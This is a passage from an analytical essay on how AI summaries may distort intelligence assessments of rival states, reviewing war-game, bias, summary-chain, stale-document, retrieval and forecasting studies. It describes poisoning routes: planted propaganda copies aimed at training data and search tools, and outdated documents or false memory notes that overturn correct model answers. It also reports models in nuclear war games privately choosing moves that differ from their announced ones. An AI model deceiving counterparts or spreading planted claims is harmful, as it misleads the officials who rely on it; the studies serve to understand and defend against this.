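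The specialists' judgment of realism is also open to question. They compared the AI's play with their own understanding of Russia, and they may recall vivid episodes of Russian brinkmanship more easily than months of routine caution. The institute did not have a human team play Russia for comparison, and Western officers in that role might have been just as restrained.

### Agreement with whom?

Solopova and colleagues compared six models with students at American universities who had played four simulations. The models received the same briefings and menus of actions as the students. Three simulations were about international tensions (in the Arctic, in the Middle East, and between the United States, China and Taiwan), and the fourth was about an American wildfire. For each government or organization, a player chose economic, security and political actions.

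In the first round the models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. That is about the rate expected from chance, since random choice from menus of three to six options would produce a match 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that models and people update their strategies differently. But their published prompt called for both rounds' moves in a single answer, whereas the students chose their second moves after discussing the results of the first. Agreement may have fallen simply because the models lacked what the students had learned from the first round.

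Even high agreement would not have proved that a model understood China or Russia. American students playing China act on their own idea of China, and a model that had learned the same idea would often agree with them. A model could therefore score well on this test and still be mirror-imaging.

The models' explanations are more revealing. All six models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and limiting risk, and seldom in openly adversarial terms. This was as true of Qwen, a Chinese model, as of the American ones, which counts against a simple link between a developer's nationality and the worldview its model expresses. But the measure is rough, because GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories and one category covered both deterrence and de-escalation, so a Russian official's wish to frighten NATO could have been grouped with a wish to calm it.

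### When a model misreads another model

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, could check models' judgments of an opponent against what the opponent actually did. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, announced its own move and then privately chose its actual move, which could differ from the announced one.

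At low levels of conflict Claude usually did what it had announced, but at the nuclear level it often went further. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne calls that projection, because GPT-5.2 itself preferred consistency and restraint and so did not recognize that an opponent might exceed its announcements on purpose. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to observing a model mirror-imaging, and Payne says it happened only occasionally.

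GPT-5.2 had another reason to suspect that Claude had lost control. The game randomly replaced some moves with more aggressive ones, and only the player whose move was replaced knew it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. It was therefore reasonable to suspect that an opponent had not meant to go that far, even though this was wrong about Claude.

The forecasts erred in both directions. Payne scored moves on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. On average, GPT-5.2 forecast moves 43 points milder than its opponents made, roughly the distance between major conventional operations (80) and nuclear signalling (125). Gemini's forecasts were on average 55 points too aggressive, and Claude's only 6. If an agency used models to forecast a rival's moves, its choice of model could therefore make it more trusting of the rival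 or more alarmed.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned its restraint from human raters, who tend to reward diplomatic language, but he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Claude and Gemini were also trained on human ratings, and both played more aggressively, so such training doesn't have the same effect on every model. GPT-5.2 was also less restrained in games with a deadline. It won 75 per cent of them, often by escalating sharply near the end, but lost every game without one.

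One of those games shows how condensing an assessment can lose a warning. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then chose a final nuclear warning, which the game's accident rule turned into all-out war, so the forecast was less wrong than the outcome suggests. Still, an official who received only the forecast would not have known that Gemini thought GPT-5.2 might be preparing a strike.

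### A sinking with no known cause

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, studied a judgment much closer to an intelligence analyst's. They repeated three foreign-policy experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, using GPT-4o to play the participants. In one, participants read about a vessel sinking, either with or without deaths, and judged how likely it was that a rival sank it on purpose. People thought hostile intent was more likely when there were deaths, although an accident can also kill a crew.

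Simulated individuals made the same error, and so did simulated leaders who first heard from advisers. Simulated groups of equals showed no clear effect, although human groups did. In the transcripts the researchers describe, the advisers kept returning to the words "without further information" in the task. They raised the possibility of mechanical failure, asked for more intelligence and mostly judged hostile intent unlikely.

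The AI groups may have reasoned better than the people in this case, but seemingly because of three words in the question, and an intelligence report won't always contain such a reminder. They also disagreed with each other less than people did. On a scale where zero means unanimity, the average variance in the final judgments of groups of equals was 0.021 for AI and 0.037 for people. That comparison is shaky because the researchers could use only 133 of 495 eligible pairs of groups for this task, counting both kinds of group. If it holds up, a leader who consults several simulated advisers may take their agreement as strong evidence even though one model produced all their answers.

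Another of the experiments tested whether people and GPT-4o value a proposal less when it comes from an adversary. Individual people showed no significant effect, and GPT-4o showed one only when it had no personal profile to imitate. The evidence for a stable bias against a rival's proposals is therefore weak.

### From playing a state to summarizing reports about one

A model playing a state in a game needs some idea of what the state wants in order to choose a move, while a model writing a summary can leave the motive out. So the rates of nuclear use in Payne's games, or the number of times the AI's Russia backed down, don't show how often AI summaries misstate a rival's intentions. The experiments are more useful as evidence of what a model might add when a report leaves a gap, and of how much a phrase in the request could change that addition.

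The studies don't suggest that models explain every rival's behavior in the same way. In the George Mason game and the student simulations, models were restrained and cooperative. In Payne's games, they never chose any of the eight options for making concessions. In an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne summarizes, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The design of each game probably explains much of the difference, since Wolfe's prompt penalized escalation while Payne's games always had a winner and a loser. Similarly, an AI summary of the same report might give different motives depending on whether the user asks for "signs of coercion" or "reasons for the exercise."

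Lamparth and colleagues also found that models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. A summary with this fault might describe a cautious committee and an impulsive autocrat as if both weighed the same risks. Readers would be most likely to miss the error when the description was flattering or familiar, such as saying that a state "seeks to restore deterrence".

An agency that tries to correct for mirror-imaging could easily cause the opposite error. Wolfe recommends that future prompts include sensitivity to humiliation, escalation over status and a leader's taste for brinkmanship. That is sensible for a war game, where the organizers want an opponent that behaves like Russia, but it would be dangerous in a prompt for summarizing reports. A model told that the rival reacts violently to humiliation may connect the extended exercise with the minister's speech even though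 no source does. An analyst who later cites the summary as evidence that the rival is easily humiliated would be repeating an assumption from the prompt.

### False certainty or a wider view?

Some critics of generative AI expect it to make governments more certain of hostile intent than the evidence justifies. They use the term "synthetic foresight" for futures that a model invents and officials start to treat as predictions. In a typical case, a missile unit would leave its base for an annual exercise. Analysts could see several explanations, but a system that labels the movement "escalatory, high confidence" and shows an animation of a predicted strike would make officials less likely to consider them. The critics add that writing about war covers escalation far more fully than crises that ended quietly, so a model has more examples of escalation to imitate.

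This argument relies heavily on invented scenarios and is mainly about systems that simulate the future, not those that summarize reports. Zhu and colleagues' cautious advisers are evidence against the idea that models generally read ambiguity as hostility. But Belem and colleagues found that most of the models they tested raised the certainty of a text more often than they lowered it. A summary could therefore give a mild interpretation of a rival and still state it too firmly.

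Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler are more hopeful, arguing that AI, which feels no fear, could help leaders in a nuclear crisis see the situation from the other side and find room for restraint. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* reports that they think AI can help decipher a rival's multiple motives, but should complement human judgment rather than replace it, partly because it can't experience trust or fear. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that AI is more useful for laying out many plausible routes to escalation than for predicting which one a crisis will take.

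Payne's games give this view partial support. In one, Claude wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations as plans for a first strike, and it de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral just as clearly but escalated sharply to avoid looking weak. Understanding the other side's fears did not reliably lead to restraint. But Holmes and Wheeler want a person to make the decision, and an AI's description of those fears might still help that person.

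The two sides also have different tools in mind. A tool that gives one motive and a confidence score is likely to narrow a reader's view, while one asked for the three best explanations, with the evidence for and against each, might widen it. An ordinary request for a short summary is closer to the first case.

An experiment could show which effect is stronger. One team would play the rival and write down its real intentions before each move. Officials on the other side would then receive the same reports in one of four forms: in full, in a human summary, in an AI summary, or in an AI summary with a separate account of how the rival might see events. They would estimate the chance of an attack, and the researchers would compare those estimates with what the rival team had written. If the AI summaries made officials more confident but no more accurate, the critics would have a strong case.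 If the account of the rival's view made them more accurate, that would support Holmes and Wheeler. Only one side should use AI at first, because two governments with such tools could also influence each other, which would make the causes harder to separate.

Suitable people can be recruited for this. The Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University describes two large crisis simulations in which a researcher named Whyte tested military and policy professionals. The participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when AI had authority to decide, but behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis when it was only a tactical aid. That suggests officials may not become more careful just because a summary came from a machine.

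The rival team would have to intend real harm in a good share of the games. If it planned an attack in only one game out of ten, a tool that always suggested a peaceful motive would be right in the other nine, and would seem to prevent misperception even though it missed every planned attack.

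## Do popular labels get into AI summaries?

A model can add a description of the rival as well as a motive. Suppose the report on the extended exercise refers throughout to "the rival's navy", and the summary begins, "The increasingly aggressive regime has extended its exercise by four days." The number of days is right, but nothing in the report supports "increasingly aggressive", and "regime" carries a judgment that "government" does not. Readers who already see the rival as an enemy, as Dulles saw the Soviet Union, are unlikely to notice either problem.

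A label can get into a summary simply because it is common. A model trained on thousands of articles that call a state aggressive is more likely to use the word when it names that state. The report in the prompt counteracts this by making its own words more likely, so labels probably appear less often when the report is detailed.

Shortening also favours labels. An analyst might write that a state "has seized disputed territory twice since 2010 but has also given up two claims through arbitration". A summary can replace those 16 words with "expansionist", which leaves out the arbitration. A label can also come from the report itself, if an agent quotes a minister who calls the rival reckless and the summary repeats the word without attributing it to the minister.

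None of the studies below counted how often popular labels get into AI summaries of intelligence. Some test whether models treat countries differently when the facts are the same, and others show what remains after models condense a text repeatedly.

### The same act under two names

*Poli-Bias*, from August 2026, mainly tests whether a model's analysis of an attack changes when the attacker and the victim trade places. Its researchers wrote 61 scenarios of war crimes and other violations of international law. They filled in the countries both ways, so that Armenia attacked Azerbaijan in one version and the reverse happened in the other. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, classified the act in law, rated its severity, and argued each side's case. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared 5,600 pairs of answers and scored their differences from 0 to 3 on each of five points, including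 loaded wording, severity and the assignment of responsibility, for a maximum of 15.

For countries in conflict or tension, the models' average scores ranged from 2.87 to 4.96, which was 0.50 to 2.11 points higher than for invented countries and friendly pairs such as France and Germany. When the researchers reworded only the opening line of the prompt, the answers still differed by an average of 2.54 points. When they swapped the countries in the same scenarios, the average difference was 3.78 points, so about two-thirds of the measured difference was noise unrelated to the countries. Loaded wording was more sensitive to the swap than most of the other points, rising from 0.30 to 0.62 out of 3.

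In one scenario, an army abducted 3,500 children and forced them to fight. Mistral Small 3.2 added a section on possible genocide when the army was Azerbaijan's, but did not mention genocide when it was Armenia's. A single difference like this could be chance, but across many pairs the same countries tended to get milder treatment. When the treatment clearly differed, it was milder for Israel than for Iran in 89 per cent of cases, for Ukraine than for Russia in 86 per cent, and for the United States than for China in 76 per cent.

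Some of that lean may have come from the judge, which is also a language model. On a smaller set of answers, hiding the countries' names from Claude cut the share favouring Israel over Iran from 87 to 64 per cent, and the share favouring the United States over China from 79 to 54 per cent. For Ukraine and Russia, the share fell only from 82 to 72 per cent.

*Poli-Bias* counts a model as unbiased if it treats identical acts identically. This is a good standard for summaries, because the facts are in the report and the country's name should not change how a summary describes them. However, the standard also penalizes some accurate remarks. In a scenario where Yemen's forces dropped a 2,000-pound bomb, Qwen3.5-397B generated a comment that they lack the capacity to do so, and it generated no such comment when the bomber was Saudi Arabia. An analyst would want to know that a report is implausible,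 but that warning belongs in a separate comment rather than in the summary of the report's contents.

A benchmark by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI also swaps the countries in its scenarios, but it asks models for advice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) turned 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions for seven models. In one scenario, a state that has rejected a border treaty can accept the existing border or send troops into the disputed area. When the choice was between force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India.

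Jensen and colleagues state that the questions have no correct answers, so it is hard to say what an unbiased result would have been. Calling the differences a bias implies that every country should get the same advice, but a state's strength and alliances affect what it can sensibly do. A second analysis, limited to scenarios that all five countries shared, gave mostly the same results, so the choice of scenarios does not explain the differences.

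Labels don't readily explain the gap either. A model that associated Russia with aggression might recommend force when advising it, or might recommend against force because it treated Russian force as less legitimate. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a summary for policymakers, attributes the pattern to the training data, but the benchmark did not test that explanation. Giving advice is also less like summarizing than describing is, so these figures provide little evidence about which adjectives would appear in a briefing.

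### Comparing models with a country's record

Treating all countries alike is not the only possible standard. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, argue that countries do behave differently, and define bias as the gap between a country's real characteristics and a model's picture of it. For the real characteristics they turned to 722 records of the United Nations Security Council. They gave four models, all small or old by late 2026, five tasks about its permanent members:

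| Task | What counts as unbiased | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two members is more "uncooperative" or "irresponsible" | A ranking calculated from votes on failed drafts | All models put China in a worse light than the ranking on 6 of 8 council functions, and Britain in a better light on 6 or 7 |
| Rank the members as contributors or worst actors on a topic | A similar ranking by topic | China came out worse than its ranking on 6 or 7 of 7 topics, and the United States better on 6 or 7 |
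| Vote as a given member on 66 drafts that failed | The member's real vote | France, Britain and the United States came out too supportive, while results for China and Russia varied by model |
| Guess who vetoed a resolution that in fact passed | Naming nobody | Models named Russia about 240 to 580 times in some 650 resolutions, and Britain at most twice |
| Write neutral headlines about a failed draft | Equal similarity to favourable and hostile headlines | A slight lean against Russia and towards France |

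The real vote is the strongest of these standards. The calculated rankings, which Choi and colleagues themselves call a "pseudo" standard, are much weaker. They give half a point for a vote in favour, nothing for an abstention and minus one for a vote against, then adjust for who sponsored the draft. They don't account for what the draft would have done. They rank China first of the five on human rights. A model that ranks it lower may be repeating a label, or it may be using evidence other than votes.

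The veto task is also doubtful. It has a false premise and requires a name as the answer, and anyone who knows how often Russia has used its veto would guess Russia.

Writing headlines is the closest of the five tasks to summarizing. The model received the draft and the votes and wrote ten neutral headlines. The researchers then compared these with headlines the model had written to flatter a country and to criticize it. On average, the two similarities differed by no more than 0.04, on a measure where identical texts score 1. Even that may overstate the bias, because an accurate headline about a draft that Russia vetoed will mention the veto, just as a hostile one would.

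The gaps were large when models had to give an opinion without evidence and small when they had the record to work from. The tasks used different measures, so the comparison is imperfect, but the pattern fits the idea that models rely on popular labels when evidence is missing. If that idea is right, the riskiest summaries are those of short, vague reports about famous countries.

### A label on the speaker

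A model can also apply a country's label to a citizen of that country. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics. The same models then gave 192,000 ratings of how far they agreed with the statements, which were shown once with no author named and again with various invented authors. With no author named, average agreement was usually above 90 per cent, whichever model had written the statement.

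All four models agreed less with statements when the stated author was "a person from China". The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, where it was about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics. On that topic, the drop was 14 points for Grok 2 and under 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 was not statistically significant. DeepSeek rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at 85 per cent when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 similarly cut its rating of a statement in favour of public healthcare from 95 to 0 when the stated author was American, because the idea did not match the American system.

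Germani and Spitale attribute this not to hostility but to a shortcut in which the models treat people as holding their government's views. The effect also depended on the topic. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more when the author was Chinese.

Such a shortcut could do harm in intelligence work. An official who disagrees with his own government may be an agency's most valuable source, because he shows that the government is divided. If one of the rival's officers said that his commanders did not want a fight, a model that takes this shortcut might treat the remark as implausible and leave it out, which would make the rival look united again.

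Here, unbiased means that the same text gets the same rating whoever wrote it. This standard is right for judging arguments but less suitable for testimony, since analysts should ask who is speaking and what that person could know. But they can't answer either question from nationality alone, and a good analyst would give an unexpected opinion a high rating, not a 0.

### Summaries of summaries

A small slant in one summary may grow if other tools summarize that summary. Psychologists study this kind of change in people with a version of the telephone game, in which each person retells the last person's story. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave material from five such studies to an early version of ChatGPT. They had it shorten the material, then shorten its own output twice more.

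Threatening statements survived best, at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than the others. In one text about a running shoe, the threat was that the strap could cause sprained ankles, and the other statements included that the fabric might smell and that the maker analysed the customer's stride. Stereotypes had a much smaller advantage. Details that fitted a gender stereotype, such as a wife cooking for her husband's boss, survived about 6 points more often than details that did not, such as her going out for drinks.

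The model also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. In one story a man "takes" an old woman's bag, which could mean he is helping or robbing her, and the summaries more often said he robbed her. This is the most worrying result for a report like the one about the fuel ships, which could equally indicate a longer exercise or a blockade.

Most of the changes happened in the first round, so a single summary can be enough to introduce them. People in the original studies had shown similar biases, and a bias towards threats can be useful. In PsyPost's *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias* (2023), one of the researchers gives the example of a climber who wants to hear about a coming storm first. An agency that warns of attacks might also want to hear about threats first, provided its readers know that the summary left out reassuring details.

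The evidence that models keep negative details is mixed. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reports that the emotions in ChatGPT's retellings stayed stable, according to 1,068 human raters. It suggests that a model might keep negative details but add enough new material to balance the mood. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites an experiment by Chuang and colleagues in which chains of models strongly favoured factual information, a bias that people do not share.

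In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, pass on "the important parts" of a text 100 times in a row, and repeated each chain 100 times. Emotional language faded, especially expressions of anger and similar morally charged emotions. Ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain, all ended at nearly the same moderate level of confidence. Hesitant texts therefore became firmer, which may be why Belem and colleagues mostly saw certainty rise, since scientific writing tends to be hedged to begin with.

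Muted language should remove some labels, or at least turn "reckless" into "assertive". But the chains of rewrites also removed what a reader needs to question a label. A 195-word news story about library repairs shrank to about 50 words and kept an average of 8.8 of its 26 tracked details. The name of the city always remained, but half of the hedges were gone after a single rewrite, and quotations did not last much longer. Another text set out three views of data privacy and who held them, and on average fewer than one of the three views remained. The final versions tended to present the subject as a neat framework, with no sign that people disagreed about it. Readers nevertheless found the texts at the end of the chains more credible and polished than the originals.

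Briefings are not rewritten 100 times, but an account of the telephone call in the strait dispute could be rewritten five times, and most of the losses in these chains came early. If hedges disappeared from briefings at the same rate, about 3 per cent would survive five rewrites. Rare additions also accumulate. If each rewrite had a 5 per cent chance of adding a label and no later rewrite removed it, the final briefing would have a 23 per cent chance of containing one.

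Real figures could be better, because an agency can tell its tools to keep hedges and a person may correct the text between steps. They could also be worse, because an intercept may pass through a translation model first, while Ghafouri and Ferrara used one model and one language throughout. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) studied chains of translations and found that adding languages or models often increased the distortion.

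### Many copies of one claim

A government or its supporters can try to make a label common by publishing the same claim on many websites. If a developer includes the copies in training data, the model could become more likely to use the label. A tool that searches the web while it writes may find ten of the copies and report that "multiple sources" describe the rival as preparing for war.

The second route leads to double counting, as in the Iraq case. Suppose a reader starts from even odds that a claim is true, and each separate report of it doubles those odds. If the reader mistakes ten copies of the claim for separate reports, they will end up 99.9 per cent sure of it. Tools that summarize public material, like the CIA's Osiris, are more prone to this than tools that use only an agency's own reports, though even a model that runs on a classified network was trained on the public web.

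Researchers and monitoring groups disagree about how well planting false claims online works in practice. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, warned in 2025 that a Moscow-based network had infected Western AI tools with Russian propaganda. Germani and Spitale think such warnings probably overstate the effect. They suggest that models trained on large and varied data may filter out disinformation more than they spread it, and they cite how closely their four models agreed. That agreement is weak evidence, because they did not test any planted claims, and models that had all learned the same false claim would also agree. Their argument is stronger for famous disputes, where a few hundred planted pages are among millions of others, than for an obscure admiral or a new missile that almost nobody else has written about.

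### When the label is true

Some labels are accurate. A state that has invaded two neighbours in ten years is more likely than most to invade a third, and an analyst would be wrong to ignore that. In Bayes' rule, that record belongs in the prior odds, which the analyst sets before weighing new evidence.

Even an accurate label can make a summary unfaithful if it presents a rival's record as part of the new evidence. Suppose an official believes, because of the rival's past, that there is a 70 per cent chance it is planning an attack. A new report fits an attack and an exercise equally well, so the figure should stay at 70. But if the summary calls the rival "aggressive", the official might assume that something in the report justified the word and treat it as evidence that doubles the odds. He would then arrive at 82 per cent, having counted the rival's past twice.

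Human analysts also use labels, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield concede that a human editor might select the same kind of details as a model. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models are worse. According to its review, studies typically find that biases are stronger in models' output than in the people and texts behind it, and many of these biases have grown with each generation of models. The country studies above don't show whether models are worse than human analysts in intelligence work, because none gave both the same tasks. Jensen and colleagues suggest doing so in future work.

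The larger difference between models and people may be how widely models share a label. *StereoTales* (2026) looked for stereotypes about social groups in the open-ended writing of 23 models and found that the models largely shared them. Twelve of the 23, for example, linked Jewish people with financial professions. Recent models also produced stereotypes, including some that score almost perfectly on standard fairness tests. If models share labels for states in the same way, changing suppliers or asking a second model to check the summary may not help much. When a draft assessment goes to another agency for coordination, an analyst there who knows the rival better may ask what "expansionist" is based on, but a second model trained on much the same articles might not flag the word.

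## Do AI summaries carry old assessments into new crises?

A whole assessment can outlive the facts behind it, just as a label can. Suppose that last year an agency judged the rival unlikely to blockade the strait, because the rival imported most of its fuel that way. In April a pipeline opened and the reason disappeared. In June, with the exercise under way, an official asks for a summary of what the rival might do. The old judgment could get into it by three routes:

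- The model's training ended in January, so it adds from memory that the rival "depends on the strait for its fuel".
- The search tool returns last year's assessment, which matches a question about a blockade almost word for word. The April report describes pumping stations, never mentions a blockade, and stays in the archive.
- Last week another officer asked a model to summarize the old assessment and saved the result. The search finds that summary, and last week's date makes it look like new evidence.

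Human analysts also carried old judgments forward when assessing Iraq's weapons, and in Israel in 1973. Researchers have tested parts of each route by which language models might do the same, but mostly with questions about medicine, law and software, where someone can look up the right answer.

### When the training is out of date

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which an official source reversed its position, such as a withdrawn medical guideline or an overruled court decision. Without documents to consult, all twelve models in the main test did worse on recent medical reversals than on old ones. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100 to 87 per cent and GPT-4o from 100 to 76 per cent. The recent questions may also have been harder.

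A later knowledge cutoff would not entirely solve this problem. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases where a model treats both the old and the new answer as plausible and can still give the old one. This may happen because the older fact appears more often in the training text, though the paper tests this explanation only indirectly.

Giving the model a current document should help, but studies disagree about how readily models accept documents that contradict their training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the quality of the documents. When Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept to their trained answer 47 per cent of the time. When Xie and colleagues wrote a fluent passage supporting the new answer, models followed it 96 per cent of the time.

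Studies also disagree about facts that change over time, which matter most in a crisis. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a document was least likely to change a model's answer about these facts. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark with the opposite result, and notes that both studies used only small models.

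In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, six open-weight models each gave the current answer to at least 86 of 87 medical questions when they had an up-to-date source, although the prompt told them to follow the source. If models treat intelligence reports the same way, old training should do little harm where a report states the new fact plainly. In the strait example, somebody would still have to give the model the pipeline report.

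### When the document is out of date

A model that readily accepts a correction may accept an outdated file just as readily. *Three Regimes* cites a test in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2 per cent of questions correctly from its training alone, but only 33.7 per cent when the prompt included a plausible document that contradicted that training.

Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly unaided and added one outdated document that had once been correct. GPT-5.5 then abandoned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 on the policies of online platforms. The last two samples are tiny, but medicine and law differ enough to show that a rate from one field can't simply be applied to another, including intelligence.

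The wording of the prompt strongly affected the results. With a neutral prompt, an outdated medical document overturned 30 per cent of a small Llama model's correct answers and 37 per cent of a small Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised those figures to 66 and 75 per cent. The paper does not specify which prompt GPT-5.5 received, so that model's medical result may be a worst case. Even without the instruction to follow the document, a heading calling it "most current" misled Qwen more often, though it had no clear effect on Llama. An intelligence archive could easily contain old files with similar headings.

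The models tested seldom inferred from a question's date that a document was outdated, though they could use an expiry date when given one. In a separate test of 50 reversals, models received the same old document twice, once with a question dated before the change and once with a question dated after it. The larger Qwen and Llama models, both from 2024, switched to the new answer in only 6 and 7 cases, respectively. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, they switched in 50 and 47.

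Nobody can know in advance how long a judgment about a rival's intentions will hold. Analysts are often trying to find out whether last year's judgment is still right. But they can record the condition it depends on, as with the Israeli theory about Egypt's air power, and a model might then be able to check that condition against newer reports. Ahmed and colleagues did not test this.

Answering a question also differs from summarizing. A faithful summary of last year's assessment would repeat the old judgment, so comparing the summary with the assessment would not reveal the missing pipeline.

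### Why a search can miss the correction

Retrieval tools favour documents that resemble the question, and a correction may use quite different words. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a software flaw is still unpatched. The original warning matches the question almost perfectly, but the note announcing the repair describes a "release" and ranks 420th among 2,300 documents. A tool that passes only the top five documents to a model would leave the note out.

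Bacellar counted a search as successful only if its results supported the right answer and included a replacement for every superseded document among them. Ordinary search succeeded for 27 per cent of questions about software flaws, 17 per cent about overruled Supreme Court decisions and 6 per cent about drug records. A second search for other documents about the same item raised the rates to between 77 and 98 per cent. It also reduced the share of questions on which GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, wrongly reported that no patch existed, from 39 to 16 per cent.

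An intelligence archive would probably be harder to search in this way. A court that overrules a decision normally names it, but an analyst writing about a pipeline may not know that the report undermines a naval assessment. A rival is also a much broader subject than a single drug or program. Bacellar proves that, in the worst case, the success rate of a search by subject alone cannot exceed the proportion of documents filed under that subject that are relevant. If 10 of 1,000 files on the rival bear on the question, that limit is 1 per cent. Real archives are unlikely to be quite so hard to search, but looking up everything on the rival is clearly not enough.

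### When a summary becomes a source

Developers increasingly give AI agents a memory, a store of notes that an agent writes for itself and retrieves later. An agency that files AI summaries beside its source reports would have a similar store. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns against summaries that turn "not checked" into "verified", because whoever retrieves the note later cannot tell that the original was unverified.

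*MemDoctor* (2026) tested the effect of such mistakes by putting wrong values into the notes of an agent built on a mid-sized Qwen model. The share of wrong answers rose by 43 percentage points, and the agent quoted the false note in 97 per cent of those wrong answers. At the end of the conversations, 80 per cent of the false values were still in memory. The increase in wrong answers was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but only 10 points when other records or the original images still supported the right answer.

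Rewriting the notes may not remove the error. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how a false claim can survive as a model repeatedly rewrites its own memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a longer loop, in which an agent retrieves a faulty rule, acts on it, and derives the same rule again from the record of its actions. According to the paper, the error doesn't have to grow, because maintenance can also remove the copies.

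Leaving a fact out of a summary can do more harm if the agent also deletes the original. *EdgeMem* (2026) describes a memory system that left a key fact out of its summary and then discarded the record containing it, so no search could recover it. The paper promotes a competing system, but the point does not depend on which system is better. Intelligence agencies normally keep their source reports, so they could recover an omitted fact if someone has time to open the report instead of the summary.

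### Forecasting a war as it happened

In a fast-moving crisis, a model has to revise its view of a rival as news arrives, and these experiments mostly don't test whether it can. Models have often read how past crises ended, and telling them to pretend they haven't does not reliably work. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) used the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, after all five of the paper's models had finished training.

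The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave the models only news published before each one. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and when it became too long for the prompt, they dropped the oldest articles. They asked three to five questions for each moment, 42 in all, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. They took a probability from each answer. The score is 1 minus the average gap between that probability and the outcome, so a forecaster who always said 50 per cent would score 0.5.

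| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Economic effects | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries and new kinds of target | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 0.67 |

The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were good at tracing material consequences. Claude wrote that insurers could effectively close the strait by cancelling cover, even if Iran did not block it. Several models also did not assume that this war would follow the pattern of June 2025, when Iran responded to American strikes with restraint. This is direct, if small, evidence against the fear that models always apply an old pattern to a new crisis.

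The models did worse at judging what governments meant. Just before the first strikes, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and treated the American build-up largely as leverage. Claude gave diplomacy a much lower chance. But when asked whether the war would spread beyond the nine countries already involved, Claude scored 0.35, worse than if it had answered 50 per cent every time.

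Li and colleagues advise against reading the scores as a benchmark. They had no human forecasters for comparison, and an event that had not happened by their cutoff might still have happened later. The models may also have had access to some later news. Li and colleagues publish a Claude answer for 28 February that discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which their timeline dates to 3 March.

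The models' expectations changed over the eleven moments, from a fairly quick settlement to a long stalemate. This is weaker evidence of open-mindedness than it seems, because the researchers asked every question separately, so the models never saw their earlier answers and had no old view to revise. Li and colleagues cite EvolveCast, a 2025 study that found that when models revised forecasts in response to new evidence, the revisions were usually too small and inconsistent. An agency that starts each summary afresh from the latest reports may therefore avoid some of the anchoring that comes from asking a model to update yesterday's summary, but it would also lose whatever yesterday's summary got right.

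### Could a tool notice change sooner?

The best argument for AI here is that people are slow to give up a view. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report by SCSP and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, observes that analysts are short of time and can be attached to their existing views. Software can monitor a country around the clock, and the threat of a reprimand won't stop it from issuing an unwelcome warning. It could also compare a month of reports with last year's assessment, which would counter the tendency Jervis described to dismiss evidence one piece at a time.

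The report identifies two promising uses: tracking signs of a coming conflict across more data than people can read, and outlining possible outcomes right after a shock, especially in places that intelligence services usually neglect. It mentions a company's reportedly accurate prediction of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and an American military system that predicted Taliban attacks. But it concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints.

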